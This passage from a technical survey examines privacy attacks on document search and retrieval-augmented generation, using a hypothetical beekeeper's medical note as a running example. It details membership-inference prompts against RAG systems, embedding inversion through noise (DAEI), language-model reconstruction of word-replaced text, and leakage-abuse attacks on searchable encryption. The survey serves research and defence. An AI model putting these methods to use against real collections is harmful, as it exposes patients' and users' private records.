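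*Is My Data in Your Retrieval Database?* (2024) describes the most direct attack. The attacker pastes the target text into the prompt and asks for a yes or no answer on whether it appears in the material the system has been given. If the system has the document, the pasted text causes it to be retrieved, and the language model then often answers yes.

Such a prompt looks suspicious, and many systems rewrite queries before searching, which can make the attack fail. *Riddle Me This! Stealthy Membership Inference for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Naseh, Peng and Suri, 2025) describes an attack that uses 30 ordinary questions the system can answer only if it has the document. For the beekeeper's note, one might be "What happened just before the beekeeper's chest pain began?" At a 1% false-positive rate, this attack found about twice as many members as earlier attacks and cost less than two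 cents per document. Simple detectors flagged the earlier attacks' prompts up to 76 times as often as these questions.

*Five Queries Are Enough* (2026) reduces the number of questions to five. The attacker splits each answer into separate claims and uses another language model to check which claims follow from the target document. The attacker treats supported claims as evidence that the system has the document, and a refusal to answer as evidence that it does not.

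Kulkarni and colleagues studied a service that retrieves worked examples for a language model. A user submits a text and a question about it. The service finds the most similar text in a private set and shows the model that text, with its question and correct answer, before asking the user's question. The attacker has a paraphrase of some text, knows the correct answer, and wants to find out whether the text is in the private set.

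The attacker sends only the first word of the text along with the question, then the first two words, and so on. If the private set contains the text, even a short opening may retrieve it, and the model can answer from the full example. If not, the model has to answer from a fragment. The attacker adds up how similar each answer is to the correct one, giving less weight to later answers:

score = Σ similarity(answerᵢ, correct answer) / i

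Here i is the number of words sent. A perfect answer after five words adds 0.2 to the score, but after fifty words it adds only 0.02, because by then the fragment may already contain the answer.

A more elaborate version also asks the service to predict each successive word of the text. The attacker uses these predictions and their own language model to estimate the probability that the service's model assigns to the text. The table shows the share of members that each version found, at false-positive rates of 1% and 10%, against two sizes of Google's Gemma model.

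| Texts | Attack | 2 billion parameters, 1% / 10% | 7 billion parameters, 1% / 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN news (NewsQA) | Answers only | 26.5% / 61.9% | 3.7% / 16.8% |
| CNN news (NewsQA) | With the attacker's own model | 16.6% / 76.9% | 63.9% / 66.9% |
| Wikipedia (SQuAD) | Answers only | 12.2% / 42.7% | 2.0% / 11.2% |
| Wikipedia (SQuAD) | With the attacker's own model | 12.3% / 76.3% | 25.6% / 61.1% |

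The answers-only attack was useful against the smaller model but close to guessing against the larger one. Both models are tiny by the standards of late 2026, so the attack may not work on current services. The other version remained effective, but it needs a service that lets the user control the prompt's layout. Taking the text and the question in separate boxes would largely block it. The 63.9% is also uncertain, because there were only 574 news texts and about six false alarms determined the threshold. The result fell to 44.1% when the attacker used a fifth of the openings.

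Kulkarni and colleagues also tried a defence in which the service answers the question several times with different examples and combines the results. Against the answers-only attack on the smaller model, combining two answers cut the share of Wikipedia texts found at a 1% false-positive rate to 1.6%. For news texts, the share was still 25.9% with two answers and 8.0% with five.

In this experiment, the researchers tested every text twice, once with it in the private set and once without it, so the text's date, source or other properties couldn't explain the difference in results. This is easy to do with a document collection, because removing a document doesn't require retraining a model.

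False alarms could be more common in a hospital's collection than in these test sets, because a hospital may hold ten notes about the same patient, and a question meant to detect one of them might be answerable from another. The attacker would then be wrong about that note but would still learn that the person had been a patient there. An attacker who has no copy of any note, and knows only that the patient is a beekeeper from Ostley, can also ask the system which drug that beekeeper takes. If the system replies "lithium", it has disclosed the treatment as well as the note's presence.

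## Differential privacy: what is proved and what attacks find

Differential privacy uses a number, ε (epsilon), to limit how much one record can affect an output. A randomised procedure M satisfies it if, for any two sets of data D₁ and D₂ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D₂) ∈ S]

With ε = 0.1, changing one record can make an output at most 1.11 times as likely. With ε = 1 the factor is 2.7, and with ε = 10 it is about 22,000. The same factor limits membership inference, so at ε = 1, an attack that wrongly flags 1% of non-members can find at most 2.7% of members.

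*The Double-edged Sword of LLM-based Data Reconstruction* (Meisenbacher, Bodea et al., 2025) relies on two further properties of the definition. Any computation on the output has the same ε, provided it uses nothing else about the input. Privacy losses also add up, so two releases about the same record, with ε₁ and ε₂, have a combined limit of ε₁ + ε₂.

### What counts as one record

A value of ε means little without a definition of what counts as one record. In document search, a record can be a training document, an indexed document or a single word.

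If the record is a training document, the proof covers the encoder's weights. The usual method limits how far one document can move the weights at each training step, then adds random noise to the step. It normally satisfies a slightly weaker definition of differential privacy, which adds a tiny allowance to the bound. Someone who holds the hospital's encoder learns little about whether the beekeeper's note was in its training data. But if the patient has ten notes, a privacy limit of 1 per note becomes 10 for the patient. Pang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Reconstruction of Differentially Private Text Sanitization via Large Language Models*, cite earlier work in which private training substantially reduced leaks of personal details from GPT-2, while removing such details from the training text did not fully prevent leaks.

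Differentially private training doesn't protect a note that the finished encoder embeds later, because the proof covers only the training data. The embedding step itself has no finite ε, because the encoder is deterministic and gives the beekeeper's note a different embedding from almost any other text.

If the record is an indexed document, differential privacy suits totals over the collection. One note changes each word's document frequency by at most one, and random noise of about that size can hide the change. But the beekeeper's note contains 20 different words, so hiding its effect on all of them takes about 20 times as much noise in each count. That noise would be much larger than the count for "beekeeper", which is four.

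Storing a separate protected form of each document is harder still, because the definition must then hold between any two documents. This version is called local differential privacy. Suppose ε is 1 and the beekeeper's note has a 90% chance of scoring high enough to appear in a search for "beekeeper". Every other note would then have at least a 33% chance of scoring that high, so the search would return about 33,000 of the 100,000 notes. Researchers who want usable documents have therefore treated each word, rather than each document, as the record, or accepted a very large ε, or both.

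### SynTF: replacing the words in a bag of words

Weggenmann and Kerschbaum (2018), in *SynTF*, designed a private substitute for a bag of words. Its purpose is to stop an attacker from identifying the author while leaving the topic recognisable. It works as follows:

1. Count the document's words, leaving out numbers and common words such as "the", and divide each count by the total. The results serve as probabilities.
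2. Draw one word, v, at random with those probabilities.
3. Replace v with a word w from the whole vocabulary, choosing similar words more often.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 n times, and store the counts of the replacement words.

Step 3 uses the exponential mechanism, a standard tool of differential privacy. Each possible replacement has a rating ρ(v, w), which SynTF assumes to lie between 0 and 1, and

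Pr[w replaces v] = e^(ερ(v, w)/2) / (sum of e^(ερ(v, w′)/2) over every word w′)

The rating is the cosine similarity of the two words' vectors, minus a penalty for shared pairs of letters. The penalty is included because spelling patterns help to identify authors. At the chosen setting, a word rates only 0.7 as its own replacement. A synonym with a cosine similarity of 0.8 and no shared letter pairs rates 0.8, which makes it about 11 times as likely to be chosen as the original word at ε = 47.5.

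Every word in the vocabulary has some chance of replacing every other, so no output rules out any document. The output length n is fixed, which hides the length of the original. Each draw satisfies ε-differential privacy, and n draws together satisfy nε-differential privacy.

The beekeeper's note has 15 words left after the first step, so about 10 of 150 draws would start from "lithium". An attacker who saw ten words close to "lithium" could make a good guess at their source. The proof accounts for this repetition by adding the privacy losses together.

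### Topics and authors in the newsgroup test

The experiment used almost 19,000 postings from 20 online newsgroups. An analyst tried to work out which newsgroup each posting came from, and an attacker tried to identify its author among the 5 or 10 people who had posted most. The attacker made a crude text by repeating each word according to its stored count, then ran standard software for recognising writing style on it.

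The table gives F1 scores for ten suspects. It includes Scrubadub, a program that removes identifying details such as names.

| Text | Finding the newsgroup | Finding the author |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| After Scrubadub | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| After SynTF | 0.60 | 0.42 |

SynTF reduced the attacker's score by 0.22, three times as much as Scrubadub did, but hurt the analyst's results slightly more. An attacker who scores 0.42 still has useful evidence, since guessing among ten equally active authors would score about 0.10. Weggenmann and Kerschbaum therefore overstate the result when they describe author identification as infeasible.

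Five suspects were easier to tell apart, and without the spelling penalty, SynTF harmed the analyst's task proportionally more than the attacker's in every test with five suspects. The attacker's task suffered proportionally more only when the penalty reached 0.3. In one of these tests, SynTF made the attack more accurate than on ordinary word counts. Weggenmann and Kerschbaum suspect that the random replacements kept the attacker's classifier from fitting its training data too closely. They chose the settings that gave the widest gap between analyst and attacker in these same tests, so the gap may be smaller on other text.

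SynTF keeps a document's topic on purpose. The topic of a medical note is often a diagnosis, which the patient would want hidden. The experiment tested classification, not search, so it did not measure how well a query would still find the right document.

### A budget of 3,810

The best setting was ε = 47.5 per word with 150 output words. The true limit per word is lower than 47.5, because anyone with the vocabulary and ratings can calculate it directly. They look for the replacement word whose probability varies most from one original word to another. This gave a loss of 25.4 per word, so for the whole document

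25.4 × 150 = 3,810

A guarantee that one document makes an output at most e^3,810 times as likely as another document does has no practical meaning by itself, because that factor has 1,655 digits. Two extreme documents, each consisting of a single repeated word, can reach this bound for one particular output. Two similar medical notes would normally be much harder to tell apart, but the theorem gives no smaller bound for them. The evidence for any protection SynTF gives in practice comes from the newsgroup test.

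Weggenmann and Kerschbaum argue that useful output requires a large ε. Suppose the vocabulary has 30,000 words and only 10 are good replacements for "lithium". In the most favourable case, all 10 have the top rating of 1 and the other 29,990 have a rating of 0. Each good word then has a weight of e^(ε/2), and each bad one a weight of 1. For an even chance of drawing a good word,

10 × e^(ε/2) ≥ 29,990, so ε ≥ 2 × ln(2,999) ≈ 16

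As in the experiment, the actual loss can be about half the setting, which here means 8 per word.

Any other mechanism would have the same problem. Suppose the vocabulary consists of 3,000 groups of ten synonyms, and every word must have at least an even chance of staying in its group. Differential privacy then requires each word to have at least a 0.5/e^ε chance of being replaced by a word from each of the other 2,999 groups. Those chances can't add up to more than one half, so e^ε must be at least 2,999, and ε at least 8. Over a 150-word document, the ε values add up to at least 1,200. Keeping the whole document to ε = 1 would leave 1/150 for each word, and the replacements would be almost random.

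### Privacy that depends on distance

Many later methods relax the definition. They still limit how well an attacker can tell two words apart, but the limit grows with the distance d between the words' vectors:

Pr[M(x) = z] ≤ e^(ε × d(x, x′)) × Pr[M(x′) = z]

Suppose "lithium" is at a distance of 0.5 from the name of another psychiatric drug and 6 from "helmet". At ε = 1, the factor is 1.6 for the two drugs and 403 for "lithium" and "helmet". An attacker may be unable to tell which drug the patient takes but can easily learn that it is psychiatric, which may be what the patient most wants to hide.

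A common method of this kind is CMP, also called MadLib. It adds random noise to a word's vector and outputs the word nearest to the result. Words with few close neighbours tend to stay unchanged, so a variant named after the Mahalanobis distance reshapes the noise for them.

In *Preserving Privacy When Processing User Queries in IR*, De Faveri tested both methods on search queries. The user's computer sent 20 altered versions of each query to the search engine, then used the original query to reorder the returned documents. The table shows the share of words each method left unchanged and the ranking quality, measured by nDCG, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives more credit for relevant documents near the top.

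| ε | CMP: words unchanged | CMP: ranking quality | Mahalanobis: words unchanged | Mahalanobis: ranking quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | under 1% | 0.005 | under 1% | 0.000 |
| 5 | under 1% | 0.039 | under 1% | 0.034 |
| 10 | 15% | 0.585 | 6% | 0.410 |
| 15 | 65% | 0.595 | 39% | 0.593 |
| 20 | 94% | 0.601 | 79% | 0.595 |
| 25 | 99% | 0.599 | 96% | 0.595 |
| 30 | 100% | 0.599 | 99% | 0.598 |
| 50 | 100% | 0.599 | 100% | 0.599 |

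CMP at ε = 10 changes 85% of words but loses almost no ranking quality. The 20 versions explain much of this. If each word has a 15% chance of surviving in each version, it has a 96% chance of surviving in at least one. The search engine receives all 20 versions, so the privacy loss adds up to 200 per word, rather than the 10 for a single version.

These results don't carry over directly to stored documents. A hospital would normally store one altered version of each note, and the search engine would have no original to use for reordering.

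### Noise added to stored embeddings

An operator can also add noise to a document's embedding before storing it. Researchers commonly add an independent random error with a standard deviation, σ, of 0.01 to each of the embedding's 768 numbers. According to *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026), Morris and colleagues found that this badly weakened vec2text while barely affecting search.

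Search still works despite the noise because a query's similarity score depends on only one direction of the embedding, whereas an attacker can use all 768. For embeddings of length 1, the noise moves each embedding by about 0.28 but changes its similarity to a given query by only about 0.01.

The formal protection at this noise level is very weak. Suppose an attacker has narrowed the beekeeper's note down to two versions that name different drugs, and the two clean embeddings have a cosine similarity of 0.99. The squared distance between them is 2 − 2 × 0.99 = 0.02. With this kind of noise, the logarithm of the odds in favour of the true version averages

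distance² / (2σ²) = 0.02 / 0.0002 = 100

An attacker who can compute both clean embeddings would almost never pick the wrong one. Reducing the figure to 1 would require σ = 0.1. Each similarity score would then have a random error of about 0.1, and among 100,000 notes, a few scores would rise by 0.4 or more by chance, enough to displace the right results.

Vec2text fails on noisy embeddings because it compares the stolen embedding with the embedding of its latest guess. If the encoder adds fresh noise to every output, the difference between the two embeddings contains noise from both. As the guess improves, noise becomes most of the difference. An attacker can partly remove this cause of failure.

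Wang and colleagues built an attack, DAEI, that cleans both embeddings before comparing them. Their attacker can query the encoder but receives only noisy embeddings. Ten queries with the same text are enough to estimate σ to within about 1%. The harder problem is to train a network, h, to remove noise without ever seeing a clean embedding. DAEI uses a result from statistics called Stein's unbiased risk estimate. For a noisy embedding y with d numbers, training minimises

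|h(y) − y|² + 2σ² × (sensitivity of h to y) − dσ²

The first term penalises large changes to the embedding. The second penalises a network that copies every small fluctuation in its input. On average, the expression equals the squared distance between the network's output and the unknown clean embedding. The attacker then trains vec2text on the cleaned embeddings and adjusts both networks together.

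The table shows results on texts of up to 32 tokens at σ = 0.01. Word overlap is an F1 score that ignores word order.

| Attack | GTR-base: BLEU | GTR-base: word overlap | GTE-base: BLEU | GTE-base: word overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vec2text, no noise | 0.63 | 0.87 | 0.44 | 0.76 |
| vec2text, trained without noise | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| vec2text, trained with noise | 0.19 | 0.58 | 0.12 | 0.40 |
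| DAEI | 0.49 | 0.77 | 0.32 | 0.63 |

The attack also worked on some kinds of text missing from its training data. On medical exam questions it raised BLEU from 0.17 to 0.49, but on news articles only from 0.05 to 0.08. The researchers had trained the attack for noise of 0.01, but it still reached a BLEU of 0.40 on GTR-base when they doubled the noise to 0.02, down from 0.49. They didn't test larger amounts of noise, measure search quality themselves, or report how often DAEI recovered names.

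An attacker could probably do better than DAEI by using either of two methods that DAEI does not use. One is to send the same guess to the encoder 100 times and average the answers, which removes nine-tenths of the noise from the guess's embedding. The other, available when the encoder is public, is to compute a noise-free embedding of every guess.

### Language models that restore altered text

Methods like CMP replace words one at a time, without considering the rest of the sentence. If "lithium" is changed to "cobalt" but "bipolar disorder" is left in, a language model may be able to infer that the patient takes lithium.

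Pang and colleagues gave language models short Wikipedia texts that CMP had altered and asked them to recover the originals. They counted an attempt as successful if it restored at least one lost identifying detail, such as a name, number or date. The table shows the success rate, then the share of all lost details that the model recovered. They fine-tuned OPT for the task and gave the other models only instructions.

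| Model | ε = 12 | ε = 8 | ε = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94% / 56% | 77% / 27% | 9% / 1% |
| GPT-4o | 91% / 47% | 65% / 17% | 6% / 0.7% |
| Llama 2 70B | 72% / 23% | 44% / 8% | 4% / 0.3% |
| OPT 6.7B, unseen texts | 64% / 18% | 45% / 8% | 4% / 0.5% |

The success rates overstate how much was recovered. At ε = 8, Claude restored something in 77% of the texts but only about a quarter of the missing details overall.

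A more serious objection is that the first three models had probably been trained on the original texts. Pang and colleagues assume this because they are concerned with text that was once public and later became private. In one example, the altered text was recognisably about the 2014 Eurovision Song Contest. The models restored the host city, and some added presenters and dates that weren't in the original passage. A model couldn't fill in details of the beekeeper's note from memory in this way unless the note was in its training data.

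In the last row of the table, OPT did about as well on unseen texts as it did on Wikipedia texts from its training data, where its success rates were 64%, 52% and 9%. This partly answers the objection, because it shows that attackers don't always need a model that has memorised the text. But the unseen texts were also about public events, and general knowledge helps far more with those than with a patient's private details.

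Pang and colleagues also tested a method that paraphrases whole texts under differential privacy. Language models restored fewer lost details from its output, mainly because the paraphrases had lost so few. One paraphrase still contained the contest's year, city, winning song and singer. A low reconstruction rate therefore does not show that a person's privacy is protected if the paraphrase still names them.

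Meisenbacher and colleagues tested four word-replacement methods on restaurant and business reviews, posts from a mental health forum, and Enron emails. They gave every text in a collection the same total privacy budget and divided it among the text's words. Their attacker showed a language model three pairs of altered and original texts, then asked it to restore other altered texts. The restored texts were nearly always more fluent than the altered ones and closer in meaning to the originals.

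Restoring altered text did not always make its author easier to identify. The table shows how often a classifier named the right author of text altered by CMP, before and after GPT-4o mini restored it. One attacker trained the classifier on original texts, and the other trained it on texts altered or restored in the same way as the target.

| Text and ε per word | Classifier trained on originals | Classifier trained on matching texts |
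|---|---|---|
| Reviews, ε = 1 | 20% → 11% | 74% → 26% |
| Emails, ε = 10 | 12% → 23% | 28% → 26% |

The best attack on the reviews used no language model. It picked the right author out of ten in 74% of cases, compared with 95% for the original reviews, even though CMP replaces nearly every word at ε = 1. Word replacement leaves clues such as punctuation and text length, and it can also leave rare names. In one email altered at ε = 1, "thought we'd do bolinas weekend" became "privileges voyeur'd ft bolinas studios", which still names the Californian town of Bolinas. A rare name may have few neighbours close enough to replace it, so the name of a village like Ostley would be at particular risk.

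Meisenbacher and colleagues suggest that data owners could run a language model over altered texts before publishing them, since this sometimes hides the author better. The extra step can't weaken the privacy guarantee, provided the model has no other access to the originals. They caution that their models, too, may have seen the public test texts in training. They measured the usefulness of the altered forum posts by how accurately a classifier could tell whether a post concerned depression, anxiety, trauma or suicidal thoughts. The interests of analysts and patients can conflict here, because the writer may want to keep that information private.

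### The same epsilon, different risks

*Measuring Actual Privacy of Obfuscated Queries in Information Retrieval* (De Faveri, Faggioli and Ferro) introduces QuIPU, a test that compares query obfuscation methods by what an attacker can infer. The attacker is the search engine, which receives 50 altered versions of a query, averages their embeddings, and ranks about 750,000 logged queries by their similarity to the average. The risk is high if the user's real query ranks first.

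Altering every word of a query may not hide much. A user who wants to know "how cancer grows" might send "how myeloma grows", "how disease spreads" and "how melanoma evolves", which together make the original query easy to guess.

The QuIPU score compares search quality with risk as ε varies. It runs from −1 to 1 and is positive when quality exceeds risk. The table shows these scores for an attacker who makes one guess, alongside De Faveri's measurements at ε = 5.

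| Method | Words unchanged at ε = 5 | Ranking quality at ε = 5 | QuIPU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMP | under 1% | 0.04 | 0.30 |
| CusText | 56% | 0.60 | 0.04 |
| WBB | 0% | 0.55 | −0.01 |
| SanText | 100% | 0.60 | −0.25 |
| TEM | 100% | 0.67 | −0.26 |

At an ε of 5, CMP changes almost every word and makes search useless, while SanText and TEM send the user's query unchanged. WBB excludes the original word and its closest synonyms, so it never returns the original, whatever the ε. But its score is near zero, which means that the attacker's success rises about as much as search quality does.

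One reason for such differences is that ε in distance-based privacy is a rate per unit of distance, so the protection a given ε provides depends on the scale of the word vectors. CMP adds noise with an average length equal to the number of dimensions divided by ε. At ε = 8, that is 6.25 for the 50-dimensional word vectors that Pang and colleagues used, and 37.5 for De Faveri's 300-dimensional vectors. Distances between words also differ between the two sets, so the noise alone doesn't determine which is safer.

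QuIPU also has limits. The researchers put every real query into the attacker's log, which makes guessing easier than it would be for an unusual query about a beekeeper in Ostley. A single score can also hide large differences, so the underlying risk and quality figures are more informative. Two older methods without differential privacy both scored about zero, although one exposed the query about as often as it found good results, and the other hid the query well but lost more than 60% of ranking quality.

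### Where proofs and attacks conflict

None of these attacks disproves a theorem. To do that, an attack would have to tell two inputs apart more reliably than e^ε allows. The attack on clinical BERT found 79.2% of members while wrongly flagging 10% of non-members, a ratio of about 8. That would have refuted a claimed ε of 2, which allows a ratio of at most about 7.4, but the hospital model had no claimed ε.

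Large ε bounds are almost impossible to refute by experiment. In a test with 10,000 non-members, the lowest false-positive rate above zero is 1 in 10,000, so the test can't demonstrate a ratio of true-positive to false-positive rates above 10,000 or refute an ε above about 9. No experiment could refute SynTF's bound of 3,810, even if the method protected no one.

In other cases the proof covers something different from what the attacker learns. Embedding inversion doesn't conflict with private training, because the proof doesn't cover the document whose embedding was stolen. DAEI shows that a little noise doesn't stop inversion, but noise of 0.01 never carried a strong guarantee. An attack that relies on a Wikipedia page memorized by a language model uses a second source, and differential privacy limits only what the protected release adds. When a model instead infers a missing word from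 its neighbours, the relevant limit is the sum of the limits for every word in the text, which is usually enormous even if each one looks modest.

The attacks conflict with what people conclude from the proofs, not with the proofs themselves. Pang and colleagues describe the common expectation that the randomness makes it "(nearly) impossible" to recover the protected details, but no theorem guarantees this at the settings that keep text useful.

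Attack results could actually contradict a claimed guarantee for private training, because ε can be small when the output summarises many documents. A hospital that claims ε = 1 for its encoder could test this by inventing notes, adding a random selection of them to the training data, and trying to detect which ones were included. Detecting clearly more than 2.7% of the included notes at a 1% false-positive rate would point to a mistake in the proof or the software.

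## Encrypted and private search: proofs and measured leakage

Adding noise or replacing words changes what a search engine stores. Encryption keeps the documents exact but makes them unreadable without a key, and special forms of it let a server search them without that key. Security proofs establish limits on what the server can see, but researchers have shown that it can still work out private facts from what it does see.

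### How a server searches encrypted documents

Searchable encryption works in four steps:

1. The hospital creates a secret key and keeps it from the company that runs the server.
2. The hospital builds an inverted index, encrypts the index and the notes, and uploads both.
3. To search for "lithium", a doctor's computer combines the word with the key to produce a token, a meaningless string such as "9f3a", and sends it to the server.
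4. The server uses the token to find one entry in the index, which lists the matching notes. It returns those notes, still encrypted, and the doctor's computer decrypts them.

The proofs show that the server learns nothing beyond a stated list of leaks. The most important are the access pattern (which documents match each token) and the search pattern (whether a search repeats an earlier one), which leaks because a word always produces the same token. As Blackstone, Kamara and Moataz explain in *Revisiting Leakage Abuse Attacks* (2020), a scheme can avoid nearly all leakage if every search takes time and traffic proportional to the size of the collection, but this is impractical for large collections.

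Even with these leaks, searchable encryption is much safer than hashing each word, which exposes every word's frequency at once. With a good scheme, the server learns which notes contain a word only when somebody searches for it. Someone who copies the encrypted index once and never sees a search learns very little. The main danger is an attacker who watches the server for a long time.

### Matching tokens to words

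Suppose the server's operator has 50,000 old notes from another hospital and knows which tokens stand for "bipolar" and "pain". Two other tokens, 9f3a and c27e, each return 500 notes. In the old notes, "lithium" and "helmet" are equally common, so the number of matches doesn't show which token is which. The operator therefore counts how many notes each unknown token shares with the known ones, and compares the counts with the old notes, scaled up to the size of the hospital's collection:

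| | Notes shared with "bipolar" | Notes shared with "pain" |
|---|---|---|
| Token 9f3a | 400 | 100 |
| Token c27e | 5 | 300 |
| "lithium", from the old notes | 390 | 110 |
| "helmet", from the old notes | 6 | 310 |

Token 9f3a almost certainly stands for "lithium". The operator now knows that 500 particular notes mention the drug, without having broken the encryption. If doctors also search for "beekeeper" and "Ostley", and the operator identifies those tokens too, it can look for a note that all three searches return.

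### How much the attacker must already know

Islam, Kuzu and Kantarcioglu proposed the first attack of this kind in 2012. When Cash and colleagues (2015) repeated it with separate documents for the attacker and the server, it recovered no searches. It worked only if the attacker knew at least 95% of the documents on the server.

Cash and colleagues designed a better attack that also uses the number of matches. If the attacker knows the whole collection, and only one word occurs in exactly 317 documents, a token that returns 317 documents must stand for that word. Each identified token then narrows the choices for the others. But Blackstone and colleagues point out that the original version recovered 40% of searches when the attacker knew 80% of the documents, and none when the attacker knew 75%. A revised version needed 75% of the documents to recover 40% of searches. An attacker seems unlikely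 to get that much of a collection whose owner keeps it only in encrypted form.

Blackstone and colleagues also found that neither attack recovered any words that occurred in fewer than 20 emails, even when the attacker knew every email. "Beekeeper", which is in four notes, would have been safe from both. The attacks that Blackstone and colleagues designed needed far less knowledge. Two of them recovered at least a fifth of searches for common words when the attacker knew 5% of the emails. One of these uses only the sizes of the returned documents, so it also works against oblivious RAM, a technique that hides which documents a server fetches. After testing many settings, they concluded that recovery was practical only for searches for common words in a scheme that reveals both which documents match and how large they are.

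A year later, Damie, Hahn and Peter (2021), in *A highly accurate query-recovery attack against searchable encryption using non-indexed documents*, removed the need to know any document on the server. Their attacker has similar documents and a few tokens whose words are already known. For each unknown token and each candidate word, the attacker computes

score = −ln(distance between the token's co-occurrence rates and the word's)

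The attack divides each count in the table above by the 100,000 notes. Token 9f3a scores 8.9 with "lithium" and 5.4 with "helmet". The gap of 3.5 measures how certain the match is. The attack accepts the most certain matches, adds them to the known tokens, and recalculates the scores with the extra columns.

Damie and colleagues simulated the attack using the Enron emails, giving the attacker 12,000 and storing a different 18,000 on the server. The owner of the 18,000 searched for 150 of their 1,000 most common words while the attacker watched the server. When the attacker already knew the words in 10 of the searches, the attack recovered about 85% of the others. With five known searches, it averaged 65%, but individual runs ranged from 6% to 87% because some known words are much more informative than others.

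These results challenge part of Blackstone and colleagues' conclusion, because similar documents are easier to get than the originals. For example, an attacker could use one employee's mailbox to attack colleagues' mailboxes. But when the documents were less alike, with the attacker holding Enron's business emails and the server holding messages from a software mailing list, the attack never recovered more than five searches. The attack was also weaker when people searched mostly for less common words, and it failed on those words when the vocabulary grew to 4,000. Most words that could single out a patient are even rarer.

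An attacker who can add documents, for example by sending emails to an encrypted mailbox, can identify search words without guessing from statistics. Ten emails, each containing a different half of a 1,000-word list, can give every word its own pattern of matches, since there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible patterns. If a later search returns only the third, fourth and ninth of these emails, the attacker knows which word was searched. This works as well for "Ostley" as for "pain", provided the attacker included it in the list. Blackstone and colleagues' version needs 4 to 16 kilobytes of added files and uses only the total size of the results, so it also works against oblivious RAM.

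The passive attacks can be less accurate on a small index. If a pair of words occurs in 0.4% of notes, it should appear in 400 notes in an index of 100,000, give or take 20. In an index of 1,000, it should appear in 4, give or take 2, so the operator can infer much less from the count. Damie, Leger and colleagues (2023), in *The statistical nature of leakage in SSE schemes*, use this kind of uncertainty to estimate how large an index can grow before attacks on it become accurate. They also argue that splitting one dataset at random between attacker and server, as most experiments do, unrealistically favours the attacker. The 85% figure comes from such a split.

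Researchers have since extended the attacks to other schemes. *Leakage-abuse Attack Against Substring-SSE with Partially Known Dataset* (2025) targets searches for parts of words, and *S-Leak* (2025) targets searches for several words at once. Even when a scheme hides the access pattern, an attacker can still learn from repeated searches, according to *Improved Leakage Abuse Attacks in Searchable Symmetric Encryption with eBPF Monitoring* (2026).

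### Padding the results or downloading the index

One countermeasure is padding, which adds false matches to the index. The doctor's computer discards them after decryption, but the server can't distinguish them from real ones. In Damie and colleagues' test, padding increased the number of index entries by 32% for a vocabulary of 1,000 words and by 166% for 4,000. Padding made the attack nearly useless against the 4,000-word vocabulary, but the attack still recovered 35% of searches with a 500-word vocabulary.

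The server can also store the encrypted index without searching it. The doctor's computer downloads the index, decrypts it and searches it locally, so the server sees neither tokens nor matches. Xu, Namavari and colleagues, in *Searching Encrypted Data with Size-Locked Indexes*, show that the encrypted index's length can still reveal its contents. They encrypted an index made by Lucene that contained one secret nine-digit number. The attacker had a list of 1,000 possible numbers, added each to the index in turn, and watched the encrypted index's length. A new number takes up more space than one already in the index, so the number that increased the length least was the secret. The attack succeeded in all 100 trials.

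Xu and colleagues fixed this with an index whose length depends only on the number of documents and the number of entries. It supports full BM25 ranking, which ordinary searchable encryption does not. The index for the complete 1.7-gigabyte Enron collection is 228 megabytes. Dividing it into parts reduced the download for a first page of results to 7.5 megabytes and the time to 690 milliseconds, but this reveals to the server which of ten groups of words the search belongs to.

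This protects the documents from the server but not from the people who search. A user who downloads the whole index has every document's bag of words, so two clinics that don't trust each other couldn't share an index.

### Hiding the query from the server

Private search hides people's queries from the server, which can still read all the documents. Many such systems use homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer do arithmetic on encrypted numbers without decrypting them.

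Suppose the vocabulary is "pain", "lithium" and "Ostley". A search for the last two words becomes the list 0, 1, 1, and the user's computer encrypts each number separately. The server multiplies these by the beekeeper's note's TF-IDF weights and adds up the results:

encrypted(0) × 1.40 + encrypted(1) × 2.30 + encrypted(1) × 3.70 = encrypted(6.00)

The user's computer decrypts the score. The server has to include "pain" even though its contribution is zero, because leaving it out would reveal that the user didn't search for it. It must do the same for every document. To fetch a document privately, the user can send another encrypted list, with a 1 at the chosen document's position and 0 everywhere else.

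Ahmad, Sarker and colleagues (2021) built a system of this kind, called Coeus, for TF-IDF. It searched 5 million English Wikipedia articles with a vocabulary of about 65,000 words, or more than 300 billion weights. On 143 rented machines, ranking the articles and fetching one took 3.9 seconds. The server can't sort encrypted scores, so it returns a score for every article, and the traffic grows with the collection. Coeus ranks articles as well as TF-IDF does, except that users can't search for words outside the vocabulary, which would rule out many village names.

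Tiptoe, by Henzinger, Dauterman and colleagues (2023), does the same for embeddings. The user's computer encrypts the query's embedding, and the server computes its similarity to stored embeddings. To reduce the work, Tiptoe sorts pages into groups in advance, and the user receives scores only for the group closest to the query. The server doesn't learn which group that is. A search of 360 million web pages took 2.7 seconds on 45 servers and used 57 megabytes of traffic, about three-quarters of which could be sent before the user typed anything. On the MS MARCO test set, the best result appeared in position 7.7 on average, compared with 6.7 for TF-IDF and 2.3 for a strong neural search engine without privacy. Tiptoe handles general questions better than exact names or addresses.

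Neither system protects the documents. A hospital could use one to hide a doctor's searches from an outside medical library, but the beekeeper's note would be readable on the server. The scores Coeus returns would also make it a poor choice for a private collection. A user who searched for "lithium" alone would learn its weight in every note, including notes they had no permission to open.

Multi-party computation can hide both the documents and the query by splitting each number into shares held by different servers. A weight of 2.30 for "lithium" might be split into 7.10 on one server and −4.80 on another. Real systems use whole numbers that wrap around at a fixed limit, so that each share looks random on its own. Each server can add its shares without contacting the others, but the servers have to exchange messages to multiply a hidden weight by a hidden query value. If they pool their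 shares, they can read the documents and the query, so the protection depends on who runs them.

### Encrypted embeddings

A faster option is to encrypt embeddings in a way that roughly preserves the distances between them. The server can then rank them almost as usual. One method multiplies every embedding by a secret number and adds random noise.

Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *More Than You Expect!*, showed that a server can infer the topics of such records without inverting any embedding. It needs only the identifiers of the records that each search returns:

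1. For every pair of records, the server divides the number of searches that returned both by the number that returned at least one. If five searches returned one or both, and four returned both, the link between them is 0.8.
2. It sorts the records into groups with strong links.
3. It names the groups, using either the known topics of a few records or an estimate of how common each topic is. For a hospital, public statistics on diagnoses might supply the estimate.

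The researchers simulated 2,000 searches that each returned 100 records. The table shows the share of records whose topic the attack identified. MedMCQA contains medical exam questions, and CIFAR-100 contains images.

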